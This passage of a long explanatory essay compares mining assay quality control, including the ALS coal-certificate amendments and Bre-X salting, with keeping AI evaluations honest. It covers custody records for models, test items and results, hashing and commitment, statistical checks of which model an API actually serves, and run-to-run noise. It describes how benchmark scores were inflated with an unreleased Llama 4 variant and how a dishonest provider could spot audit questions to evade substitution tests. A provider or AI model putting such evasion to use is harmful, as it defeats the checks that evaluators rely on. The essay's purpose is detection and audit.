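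After the story became public, two buyers asked for tests. JERA, a large TerraCom customer, had the laboratory firm Bureau Veritas test three cargoes. Korean East-West Power measured only 5,285 kcal/kg in its own sample from the *Sakizaya Leader* and asked SGS to test the umpire sample.

| Cargo | Certificate (kcal/kg) | Umpire (kcal/kg) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hakutaka* | 5,580 | 5,602 | +22 |
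| *Corona Royal* | 5,639 | 5,597 | −42 |
| *Shoyoh* | 5,385 | 5,414 | +29 |
| *Sakizaya Leader* | 5,477 | 5,396 | −81 |

JERA's results give no sign of inflated certificates. The *Sakizaya Leader* cargo is more interesting because ASIC's *Statement of Claim* (2023) also gives a figure of 5,407 kcal/kg from an internal ALS report. The umpire's result was 11 kcal/kg below that figure and 81 below the certificate, as one would expect if the laboratory had measured the coal correctly and someone had then raised the number. TerraCom's subsidiary refunded about US$67,000. This is a single cargo, and the internal figure comes from ASIC's allegations, which no court has tested.

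Umpire tests on a few more cargoes might have settled the question years earlier. ASIC listed 25 shipments with raised values, none of them among JERA's three. For the 23 with directly comparable figures, the average increase was about 80 kcal/kg. The root-mean-square difference between JERA's three results and the certificates was about 32 kcal/kg, a rough measure of the normal disagreement between two laboratories. An increase of 80 kcal/kg on one cargo would therefore be suspicious but arguable. Averaging over four cargoes would reduce the random error to 32/√4 = 16 kcal/kg, one-fifth of the increase. Three cargoes give only a rough estimate of the random error, but the point about averaging holds even if that estimate is off by half.

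According to TerraCom, the testing company kept the umpire sample. That would have been a weakness in the arrangement, because a buyer who doubted ALS would have had to rely on ALS to store the evidence and hand it over.

### How the cases ended

ASIC decided in November 2022 not to proceed against ALS, according to Argus Media's *Australian MP demands inquiry into coal export quality*. The MP, Andrew Wilkie, alleged that fraudulent certificates were common across the industry and named several other companies. Peabody and Anglo American denied the allegation, and Glencore said it had not been involved in any related investigation.

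ASIC sued TerraCom and four of its current and former officers over what they had told the stock market. Jackman dismissed the case against the officers in July 2025. ASIC had not tried to prove that Williams's allegations were true, so the judgment contains no finding on whether anyone falsified TerraCom's certificates. In August 2025 the court ordered TerraCom to pay a penalty of A$7.5 million for public statements that had harmed Williams, which it had made partly because it suspected Williams of whistleblowing. ALS had referred the amendments to the New South Wales police in 2020, but Tran (2025), in *Coal giants home free, ASIC buries TerraCom fake tests scandal*, found no indication of criminal charges over the test data. The police would not say whether they were still investigating.

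### Errors that control samples caught

Ordinary laboratory errors rarely reach a court or a newspaper. In *The Critical Importance of Monitoring Chemical Analyses in Frontier Exploration*, Bloom (1997) remarks that few embarrassing mistakes are published, although most people in exploration have encountered them. Bloom's main example comes from a mining company that shared its data anonymously, so outsiders cannot check it, but they can easily follow the reasoning.

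The company regularly added two reference samples to its batches of drill core. One contained very little zinc, on average 60 parts per million (ppm) with a standard deviation of 16, but five of its readings were between 250 and 1,100 ppm. Copper readings from the same solutions were normal, so a sample mix-up was unlikely. Some of the core contained more than 20% zinc, or 200,000 ppm, and the probe that draws each solution into the instrument apparently was not rinsed well enough between samples. Carry-over of only about 0.5% from a solution that rich would account for even the worst reading.

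The laboratory could rinse for longer, which would mean processing fewer samples, or the company could send in its visibly rich core separately. The other reference sample had not revealed the problem, presumably because it never came straight after a rich sample.

That other reference sample did reveal a different error. On its 43rd use, the copper and molybdenum results were unusually low and the zinc result was unusually high. The laboratory had dissolved separate portions for molybdenum and for the other two metals, so a single weighing mistake was unlikely to be the cause. Someone had most likely mislabelled the sample, in which case the core samples around it might have the wrong labels too. Bloom's remedy was to grind and analyse a selection of the stored crushed rock again, with new reference samples mixed in, presumably at the laboratory's expense.

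The company also sent in barren sand as a blank, and the results showed up to 540 ppm copper and 650 ppm zinc. This proved that carry-over had occurred but not where, since the sand had gone through both the grinding mill and the instrument. In an earlier experiment, Bloom had ground barren sand directly after rock containing 14.7% copper. The sand then contained 0.55% copper, nearly 4% of the rock's concentration, so a dirty mill can contaminate samples far more than a dirty probe can.

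Comparing laboratories can expose a bias that a laboratory cannot detect from its own results. When several laboratories measured gold in three candidate reference samples, one laboratory's results were far too high on all three. For one material it reported 2,588, almost 900 times the recommended value of 2.9. Bloom mentions this case to show that experienced laboratories in developed countries also make serious mistakes. Such errors also matter when laboratories' results are combined into an agreed value, because if one of ten laboratories is wrong by a factor of 900, a simple average is useless.

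### How well companies run these checks

Bloom estimated in 1997 that fewer than 1% of exploration companies had a policy of routinely adding control samples. Bloom based this on a survey of 50 people at a workshop and on personal experience. When Simón Méndez later graded 72 projects, companies were doing better, but three-quarters of the projects still had inadequate quality control or none.

| Grade | Projects reviewed 2003–2006 | Projects reviewed 2007–2010 |
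|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 3 |
| Acceptable | 3 | 11 |
| Inadequate | 11 | 19 |
| No regular programme | 11 | 13 |
| Total | 26 | 46 |

The share of projects graded acceptable or better rose from about 15% to 30%. To get the top grade, a project had to monitor precision, accuracy and carry-over as results came in, and act on problems. One consultant assigned these grades to projects that came up for audit or review, which were not a random sample of the industry.

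The same faults kept coming up:

- Companies stored the control results in a database and processed them late or never.
- The laboratory could recognise the reference samples, or the company had told it their agreed values.
- Reference samples did not match the deposit, for example because their grade was too low to be worth mining.
- Blanks came first in the batch or after barren rock instead of after rich samples.
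- Nobody had checked that the blanks were really barren.
- Duplicates went in a different batch from the originals, or to a different laboratory, so the comparison no longer measured precision alone.
- The batch for the second laboratory had no control samples of its own.

Most of these faults don't show in a written description of the programme. A company that stores its control results without reading them learns nothing from the samples it paid for, but it can still truthfully state in its technical report that it added reference samples at the recommended rate.

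Simón Méndez also criticises how companies respond to a bad reading. Many ask the laboratory to repeat the entire batch, but it is better to repeat the suspect sample and a few of its neighbours first, since the error may have affected only that sample. Many geologists also base their limits for a bad reading on the exercise in which several laboratories agreed the reference sample's value. Limits for judging one laboratory's consistency should come from its own readings, usually three standard deviations either side of their average. For Bloom's zinc, that gives an upper limit of 60 + 3 × 16 = 108 ppm, and all five bad readings were well above it.

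CONSOREM's *Quality assurance and control (QA/QC) in mineral exploration* (2013), a somewhat newer survey from a research consortium in Quebec, is more positive about some of the checks. It reviewed companies' protocols and found that blanks and reference samples had become routine from the early stages of exploration. However, a considerable proportion of the protocols did not mention duplicates, and companies that used them often analysed the results poorly. Duplicates matter because, on average, about 83% of the random error in gold results came from taking the original sample, before any laboratory work. CONSOREM reviewed protocols, which describe what a company intends to do, whereas Simón Méndez judged actual projects, so the two surveys do not show how much practice improved between them.

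### Why falsification took an outsider to expose

| Failure | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Carry-over on a badly rinsed probe | A reference sample placed after rich core |
| Carry-over in grinding or measurement | Barren sand |
| A probable labelling mistake | A reference sample with the wrong values for three metals |
| One laboratory's gold results far too high | Other laboratories measuring the same material |
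| Gold added to the samples at Busang | New holes drilled by another company |
| Amended coal certificates at ALS | A dismissed employee, the press and a forensic investigation |

In the cases that control samples caught, nobody was trying to hide anything. A dirty probe affects a reference sample the same way it affects the core next to it, so the reference sample fairly tests how the core was treated. But a person who alters results can choose which ones to alter. Staff would have had no reason to raise the result for a reference sample, which, unlike a cargo of coal, has no price or contract minimum, so it would probably have come back correct.

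A control sample can detect this kind of editing only if it looks like a paying customer's cargo until the final certificate is issued, which is hard to arrange with a shipload of coal. It may be easier in AI, where an evaluator can be given a model with a known score, presented as an ordinary submission. Even then, the test works only if anyone who might change results has as much reason to change that model's result as any other.

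## Recording what was tested: custody of models, test items and logs

The ALS investigation probably relied on the laboratory's records of its results. Mining companies also try to track the samples themselves, from the drill to the archive. The Northern Miner's *Quality control, part 2*, a commentary by a consulting geologist, defines this chain of custody as an assurance that samples have travelled securely and traceably from the field to the laboratory. An AI evaluation needs a similar record because the published score doesn't show whether the model, the questions or the marks have changed.

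### Bags, tags and signatures

Every sample needs a number that stays with it. Actlabs, a Canadian laboratory, lets clients write it on the bag in waterproof ink or put a tag inside (*New Client Orientation*, 2019). When the shipment arrives, the laboratory checks it against a form. SRC's *Geoanalytical Laboratories Chain of Custody Form* (2021), from Saskatchewan, has spaces for the security seal numbers, the sample numbers, the total numbers of samples and bags, and the receiver's initials. SGS's *Request for Laboratory Services and Chain of Custody (Mining)* (2025) also has a line for the signature of the person who handed over the samples and the date. The US Geological Survey's form, reproduced in National Academies Press' *USGS Chain of Custody Form*, adds the purpose of each transfer and the person who got the samples back.

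If a company ships 200 samples and the laboratory counts 199, the custody signatures show which two people the sample went missing between. If the missing sample was sawn core, the company can cut a replacement from the half it kept.

The consulting geologist admits that a chain of custody "cannot prevent a determined effort to tamper with samples". At Busang, the people adding the gold could have signed a truthful custody form recording that the core spent several weeks at Samarinda in the care of Bre-X's own staff. The form might still have helped an auditor, who could have asked why the core stayed there so long, or why about 4,000 sample numbers occurred twice.

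### What to record about an AI evaluation

In an AI evaluation the model, the test items and the results each need their own record, since different people usually control them.

| Chain | What to record | What someone may later need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, provider, precision, serving software, safeguards, fingerprint of the weights | Whether this is the model that people can use |
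| Items | Version of the test, use of each item (tuning or final score), everyone who has had the questions or answers | Whether the model or its developer could have seen them |
| Results | Full transcripts, grader's output, code version, purpose of each run, every edit and its reason | Whether the published figure follows from the answers |

A name is not enough to identify a model, because a provider can later give the same name to a different file. In *MemStrata*, a company's test of its own AI memory software, Yadav (2026) identified a locally run model by a fingerprint of its file. The grader, GPT-5.5, ran on someone else's servers, so Yadav could record only the requested model name and acknowledged that this does not establish which weights produced the grades.

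The same weights can give different answers depending on how someone runs them. One factor is precision, the number of bits used for each number in the model or its calculations. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) shows that changing precision can change the output even when the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The serving software can also change the output. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B served with Ollama diverged from the reference output as early as the 12th token on a set of hard science questions.

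The Geological Survey's form would nearly suit test items, but a question can't be returned once someone has read it. The list of people who have had the items should also include the model's provider, because it normally receives every question that an evaluator sends to its servers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Fewer people have access to private test sets, but someone still has to keep a list of them.

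The record of results should let an outsider recalculate the score and understand any correction. In April 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its scores for Meta's Llama 4 models after it began to accept multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the smaller model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on the firm's index, while Maverick rose only from 49 to 50. The correction was reasonable, but without a stated reason and the original answers, a seven-point jump would be hard to tell from manipulation. Running the test again cannot fully replace the original answers, because the results can differ. When Yadav repeated identical requests with the same random seed, between 1.5% and 2.3% of the marks changed.

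In its 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs of the model's work and of any language model that grades it. They should record the model version, provider, settings, prompt templates, scoring rules and the code's commit hash (an identifier that changes whenever the code does). They should also note whether safeguards were on, number each version of the evaluation, and label every run as debugging, development or final. If they change the prompts or settings, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The network's list does not include a fingerprint of the weights or the names of people who have seen the items, so these two entries in the table are based on the analogy with mining.

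Unpublished runs belong in the log as well. Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, according to Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, a competitor on the same ranking. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only through normally distributed random error, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. Numbering the runs in advance would make a missing run as easy to notice as a missing sample tag.

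### Detecting a changed score with a hash

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

Suppose a grader marks an answer wrong and saves the mark in a file containing only the character 0. The SHA-256 hash of this file begins with 5feceb66. If someone later changes the 0 to 1, the hash will begin with 6b86b273 instead. Changing any one mark in a real results file, which might contain thousands, would change the hash just as thoroughly.

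The hash is of little use if it sits next to the file, because whoever edits the results can calculate a new one. The evaluator therefore has to commit to the file, by giving the hash to someone else before anyone has a reason to change the results:

1. The evaluator adds a long random number to the results file. Without it, anyone could hash 0 and 1, see which one matched, and learn the mark early.
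2. The evaluator calculates the hash of the whole file.
3. The evaluator sends the hash, but not the file, to an outside party that records the date, such as a public log that accepts additions but no deletions.
4. When the results come out, the evaluator releases the file with its random number, or shows it to an auditor if the contents are dangerous.
5. Anyone with the file calculates the hash again. If it differs from the one in the log, the file has changed since that date.

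A mismatch does not reveal which mark changed, so it is better to hash each transcript separately as well.

A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that its contents were genuine. If someone makes up results and then hashes them, the hash will still match, just as a seal put on a bag of Bre-X's powder after the salting would have arrived intact. At ALS, a hash of the finished certificate would have matched despite the false number on it, but a hash of the first measurement could have exposed that number. The software that runs an evaluation should therefore hash each answer as soon as the model produces it. Even then, an evaluator could hash ten sets of results and reveal only the best, which is another reason to number the runs.

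### When the tested model is not the released one

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and heavily promoted Maverick's second-place ranking on LMArena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. But the model that earned this ranking was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", not the standard version that people could download. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, The Decoder reported on 12 April.

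The gap in rank probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because neighbouring models often had very close scores. Part of the experimental model's advantage also came from presentation. It wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, and fell to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for style. Outsiders could see this because LMArena had kept the transcripts and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons.

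heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had labelled its entry as experimental. But Meta did not say that the result was for a different model from the free one. LMArena's statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, says that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and announces a change in LMArena's policies. Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed the uneven quality on early problems with running the models. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

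If Meta had published a hash of the tested weights, anyone could have compared it with a hash of the downloadable weights and seen that they differed. The hashes would not have shown how much the models differed, because even a trivial change to the weights gives an entirely new hash.

Evaluators can also get the wrong model without the developer's involvement. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. They found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services, and that most of the papers were by authors in places where official access is restricted. They tested three of the services in depth. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own interface but only about 37% through the resellers. Eleven of 24 endpoints (individual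 models offered by a service) failed a test of the model's identity. Scores for harmful output were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes almost twice as high, so a safety study could have underestimated or overestimated the official model's harmful output. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the original studies, so it is not known how many of the 187 papers report wrong results.

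An honest provider can also serve a model degraded by a bug, a bad setting or coarser rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens, and Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. An evaluation during those weeks would have underestimated the model, and nobody could have learned why from a log that recorded only the model's name.

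### Checking which model is answering

An evaluator can run the claimed model on their own machine and compare its answers with the provider's, but the two sets usually won't match exactly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several providers with randomness turned off and never got complete agreement with their own copies of the models. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model, on one serving program, gave 80 different answers to the same question in 1,000 attempts. The evaluator therefore needs a statistical test that tolerates harmless differences.

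Early tests of this kind had trouble detecting subtle substitutions. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text written by a full-precision model from text written by a rounded copy, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores barely helped, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its rounded copy scored 77.8%.

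*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a more sensitive test, which needs only the text of the answers but also requires a copy of the claimed model's weights. The auditor calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation,

where the surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the answers together, so the auditor first adjusts the assumed temperature until the z values balance around zero. The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3. If there are more than an honest provider would plausibly produce under any of 16 to 19 ordinary configurations, the provider fails.

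With 200 requests, this test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model answered 10% of the requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 simulated settings, for less than $0.16 in fees. But when requests used the default settings, it completely missed an older release of the same model from the developer's own platform. Even when that release answered 25% of the requests, the test detected it only 7% of the time. When the same release came from another provider, the test detected it 69% of the time at a substitution rate of 10%. Because the test can miss some substitutes, a pass is much weaker evidence than a failure.

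The check is much stricter when the provider and the verifier share a random seed. In the method of Karvonen and colleagues, the two should then make the same random choices, and more than 98% of tokens match exactly. The verifier measures how far the remaining tokens depart from its own choices. Within 300 tokens, the method separates 4-bit rounding from honest operation with an AUC above 0.999. (AUC is the chance that an altered case looks more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5.) Small temperature changes were harder to detect when the provider and the verifier used different graphics processors.

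These methods need the weights, which rules out most outside evaluators of proprietary models. They can still check whether an interface has changed since they tested it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and compares the probabilities the interface returns for the first token of the answer. The test achieved an AUC of 0.915 on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned these probabilities. They monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found, for instance, 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM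 APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for probabilities by using questions for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a small change in the model can change the answer.

| Method | Access needed | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| *API-TAIL* | Text of answers, claimed model's weights | At most 6.9% false alarms; at least 69% detection in 13 of 16 settings with 10% substitution |
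| Shared seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | Text of answers, weights, random seed | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit rounding |
| Probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | Token probabilities from the interface | AUC 0.915 for small changes |
| Near-tied questions (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | Text of answers | About as good as the best methods that use probabilities |

A provider can defeat any of these checks if it recognises the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot specially constructed questions and send only those to the real model. It is therefore safer to run the check on the evaluation's own items, or on questions that look like ordinary use. This precaution does not help if the provider serves the real model throughout the evaluation and a different one to the public afterwards, so the checks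 have to continue after release.

### Signed records from the hardware

With hardware attestation, an evaluator does not have to infer the model's identity from its answers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the usual procedure. The processor runs the program in a secure enclave, as in the test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It hashes the code and data loaded there and signs the hashes with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The evaluator then checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

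The prototype in *Attestable Audits* links the hashes of the model, test code and test items to the score, and publishes the signed record in a public log. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that received that score, which readers of the Llama 4 ranking could not do. The model and test items can also stay secret, as in the Gemini test. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) emphasises this benefit.

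The prototype was slow largely because it ran on ordinary processors. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a graphics processor with secure hardware, it processed about 3% less text per second under heavy use and 15% less with a single request. A bigger problem is that the prototype had room only for a 4-bit version of its model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for a more precise version in a different set-up. A signed score for a model rounded in this way is authentic, but it may not apply to the version people use.

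*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes two further limits. The evaluator has to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider. The signed hashes also have to include the model file itself, but some installations hash only the software that starts the machine.

### Fixing the plan in advance

A complete and honest log can still support a misleading score if the evaluator chose the method after seeing the answers. Suppose there are five defensible ways to score a test, and each has a 5% chance of showing a difference between two equally good models. If the five were independent, the chance that at least one would show a difference is

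1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Scoring methods usually overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

Evaluators can extend custody to the plan by preregistering it, which means writing it down before they collect the data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers this best practice, and wants evaluators to document, review and approve the experiments and draft reports before setting up access to the model. The plan should specify which items count, how many runs there will be, how the grader works and when the evaluator may exclude an answer. Elicitation needs some trial and error, so the plan can leave the prompts open during tuning and require the evaluator to freeze them before the final run.

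*API-TAIL* fixed its thresholds and comparisons before scoring any answers from real providers, which makes the low rate of false alarms more convincing. Yadav registered criteria for four changes to the memory software and reported that none met all of them. Without registered criteria, it would have been easy to present a partial improvement as a success.

An evaluator can commit to the plan with a timestamped hash, as for results. Readers can then see any departures from the plan and judge whether they were justified, as they may be if a task turns out to be broken. The timestamp proves only that the plan existed by that date, and the evaluator might already have tried the model in private. The date of first access should therefore come from the developer's access logs, which could show when the first request arrived, rather than from the evaluator.

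## Repeating runs to measure noise

Suppose an evaluator's control item is a model known to score 60% on a test, and it gets 55%. The evaluator may have received the wrong model, the grader may be faulty, or the run may just have been unlucky. A score of 55% is a clear failure if the model's score normally varies by one point from run to run, but unremarkable if it varies by four. Evaluators also need to know this variation when two of them get different scores for one model. Bloom could recognise the bad zinc readings only by knowing how much the usual ones varied. A custody log doesn't record run-to-run variation, and a single run can't measure it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which deals with benchmarks graded by language models, notes that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor", and uses three runs.

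### How miners summarise duplicates

Let a and b be the grades of a sample and its duplicate. One common measure of their disagreement is the half absolute relative difference, or HARD:

HARD = |a − b| ÷ (a + b).

If the sample assays at 2.2 g/t and the duplicate at 1.8, HARD is 0.4 ÷ 4.0 = 10%, and the difference is 20% of the pair's average. *A Comparison of Shewhart, Thompson and Howarth, and Youden Plots* (2015) includes an example from the Geological Survey of Canada in which this would be just within the limit.

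For N pairs, geochemists also use the average coefficient of variation:

CV = √[(2/N) × Σ((a − b)/(a + b))²].

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average. For two readings it is √2 × HARD, or about 14% for this pair. The formula squares each pair's coefficient, averages the squares and takes the square root. According to *Average relative error in geochemical determinations* (Lawie and Stanley, 2012), only this way of averaging gives an unbiased estimate.

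Two readings can agree by luck, so one pair gives a nearly worthless estimate of measurement error. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Average Relative Error in Geochemical Determinations* (2007), recommends a very large number of duplicates. If the errors are small and normally distributed, an estimate from N pairs has a relative uncertainty of about 1/√(2N), or 10% with 50 pairs. The error also depends on the concentration being measured. Piercey notes that precision gets much worse near the lowest concentration an instrument can detect, so geologists plot each pair's difference against its average.

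These measures suit grades because the error in an assay tends to grow with the grade, but they don't work for items that a model either passes (1) or fails (0). Two passes give a HARD of zero, a pass and a fail give 100%, and two fails give 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

A simpler measure for pass/fail items is the share of items on which two runs disagree. If a model passes an item with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single result. Half the disagreement rate therefore estimates the average variance per item.

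With more than two runs, an evaluator can use the outcome consistency measure defined in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all items, where p is now the observed share of runs in which the model passes the item. An item that the model passes in all five runs or in none scores 1, and an item it passes in three of five scores 0.04. With only five runs, an item that the model has a 50% chance of passing each time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, so the measure somewhat overstates consistency.

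### Three kinds of duplicate

An AI evaluator can take duplicates at several stages, as mining companies do.

| AI duplicate | Nearest mining equivalent | What can differ between the two results |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the same transcript again | Pulp duplicate | The grading |
| Run the same item again | Coarse duplicate | The model's answer and the grading |
| Write and run a new item of the same kind | Quarter-core duplicate | The item, the answer and the grading |

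Re-grading measures the grader's noise directly. Noise from the other sources has to be found by subtracting variances rather than standard deviations, because only the variances of independent sources add. Suppose an evaluator marks answers out of 10, and the standard deviation is 0.5 for re-grading, 1.0 for re-running and 2.0 for new items. The variances are 0.25, 1 and 4. Variation in the model's answers then accounts for 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the choice of items for 4 − 1 = 3. A perfect grader would reduce the total variance by only about 6%.

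Abzalov's *Sampling Errors and Control of Assay Data Quality* uses the same reasoning to improve sample preparation at a Canadian gold deposit. Taking 200 g of powder from about 1 kg introduced an error of about 20%, while the steps before and after it introduced less than 10% each. The total error was therefore at most √(10² + 20² + 10²) ≈ 24%, and eliminating both smaller errors would still have left about 20%. Abzalov recommended taking 500 g instead, which would halve that step's error according to the usual sampling formula.

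A duplicate measures only random error if nothing else has changed, so Simón Méndez wants the same crew to take both samples by the same method. In AI evaluations, even the date can affect the score. *Dating the Model* (2026) varied the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the question. Across dates, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a general knowledge test had a coefficient of variation of 0.78%, which was larger than the variation from changing the batch size, the numerical precision or the graphics processor. At a score of 60%, that is a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point, but a re-run a month later would not be a strict duplicate if the software inserts the current date.

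*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes noise that shrinks as an evaluator adds items, prompt wordings or repeat runs from the effects of the temperature or scoring method, which don't average out. A thousand runs with one scoring method will not show how much the score depends on that method, so the evaluator has to try others and report the results.

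### One score with two margins of error

Suppose a test has 200 items. A model always passes 100 of them, never passes 60, and passes the other 40 half the time. Its expected score is (100 + 20) ÷ 200 = 60%. If the evaluator runs the same items again, only the 40 uncertain ones can change, and each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The standard error of the score is

√(40 × 0.25) ÷ 200 ≈ 1.6 points.

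The evaluator doesn't need to know the 40 items in advance. Two runs would disagree on about 20 of the 200 items, or 10%. Half of that is 0.05, and √(0.05/200) again gives 1.6 points.

If the 200 items are instead a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, another draw might contain more easy items or more hard ones. The standard error is then

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.5 points.

An evaluator needs the smaller figure to judge whether the same model would get this score again on these items, when checking a re-run, a suspected change of model or a control item with a known score. A regulator usually wants to know how well the model would do on items of this kind in general, which requires the larger figure.

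Using the wrong standard error could hide tampering. The difference between two runs has a standard error √2 times that of one run, so two honest runs of this model should be within about 4.4 points of each other 95% of the time. An evaluator who mistakenly used 3.5 points as the standard error of one run would accept a gap of up to 9.6 points, and would dismiss a 7-point increase from tampering as noise.

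Averaging ten runs reduces the 1.6 points to 0.5, but it reduces the 3.5 only to 3.1, because the items are still the same 200. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation between runs prediction noise and the variation from the choice of items data noise. When an evaluator compares two models on the same items, much of the data noise cancels, because the same items tend to be hard for both. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must normally differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing them item by item and averaging over runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

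NIST, the American standards institute, makes the same distinction in NIST AI 800-3 (2026). NIST's *New Report* defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, gives valid margins of error for generalized accuracy but margins that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

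NIST also fitted a generalized linear mixed model to the results of 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks. This technique estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, and splits the variance into a part between questions and a part within them. A set of models averaged about 83% both on questions about reading tables and on questions about formal logic. Average scores alone would not have shown that the models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but varied more from one table question to another. The technique gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check.

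### How much results vary in practice

Language-model graders can be a large source of noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), two small OpenAI models marked answers to 29 questions 50 times, and the graders' inconsistency accounted for 44.7% of the variance in the marks. The most reliable grader on one benchmark in *Rating Roulette* (2025) gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Averaging over many items reduces this noise, but not always enough to rank similar models. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the grader's noise was about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

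Agents, which work through a task in many steps, add noise of their own. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on 500 software tasks, ten times in each of 12 set-ups. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up.

Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation between runs. Qwen3-32B still scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. Two of its runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", which led to different commands, and only one run solved the task. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, a temperature of zero lowered the average score from 31.4% to 20.4% and left the standard deviation at 1.0 point. An evaluator who chose zero to make results repeatable would have badly underestimated that model.

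Repeated runs can differ partly because requests are processed in batches. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the last digit. For example, in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that the order depends on the size of the batch. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but a user can't control which other requests share it.

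The problem persists in newer models. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times per task, with the temperature set to zero where possible. Outcome consistency was low for all of them, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in more depth. An agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each and scored the programs by AUC, here the chance of ranking a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. With three runs of each, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Retraining and re-scoring a finished program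 changed its AUC by only about 0.0002. Almost all the noise therefore came from what the agent did, and repeating only the retraining and scoring would have made the results look about 50 times more precise than they were.

The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on the smallest difference that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

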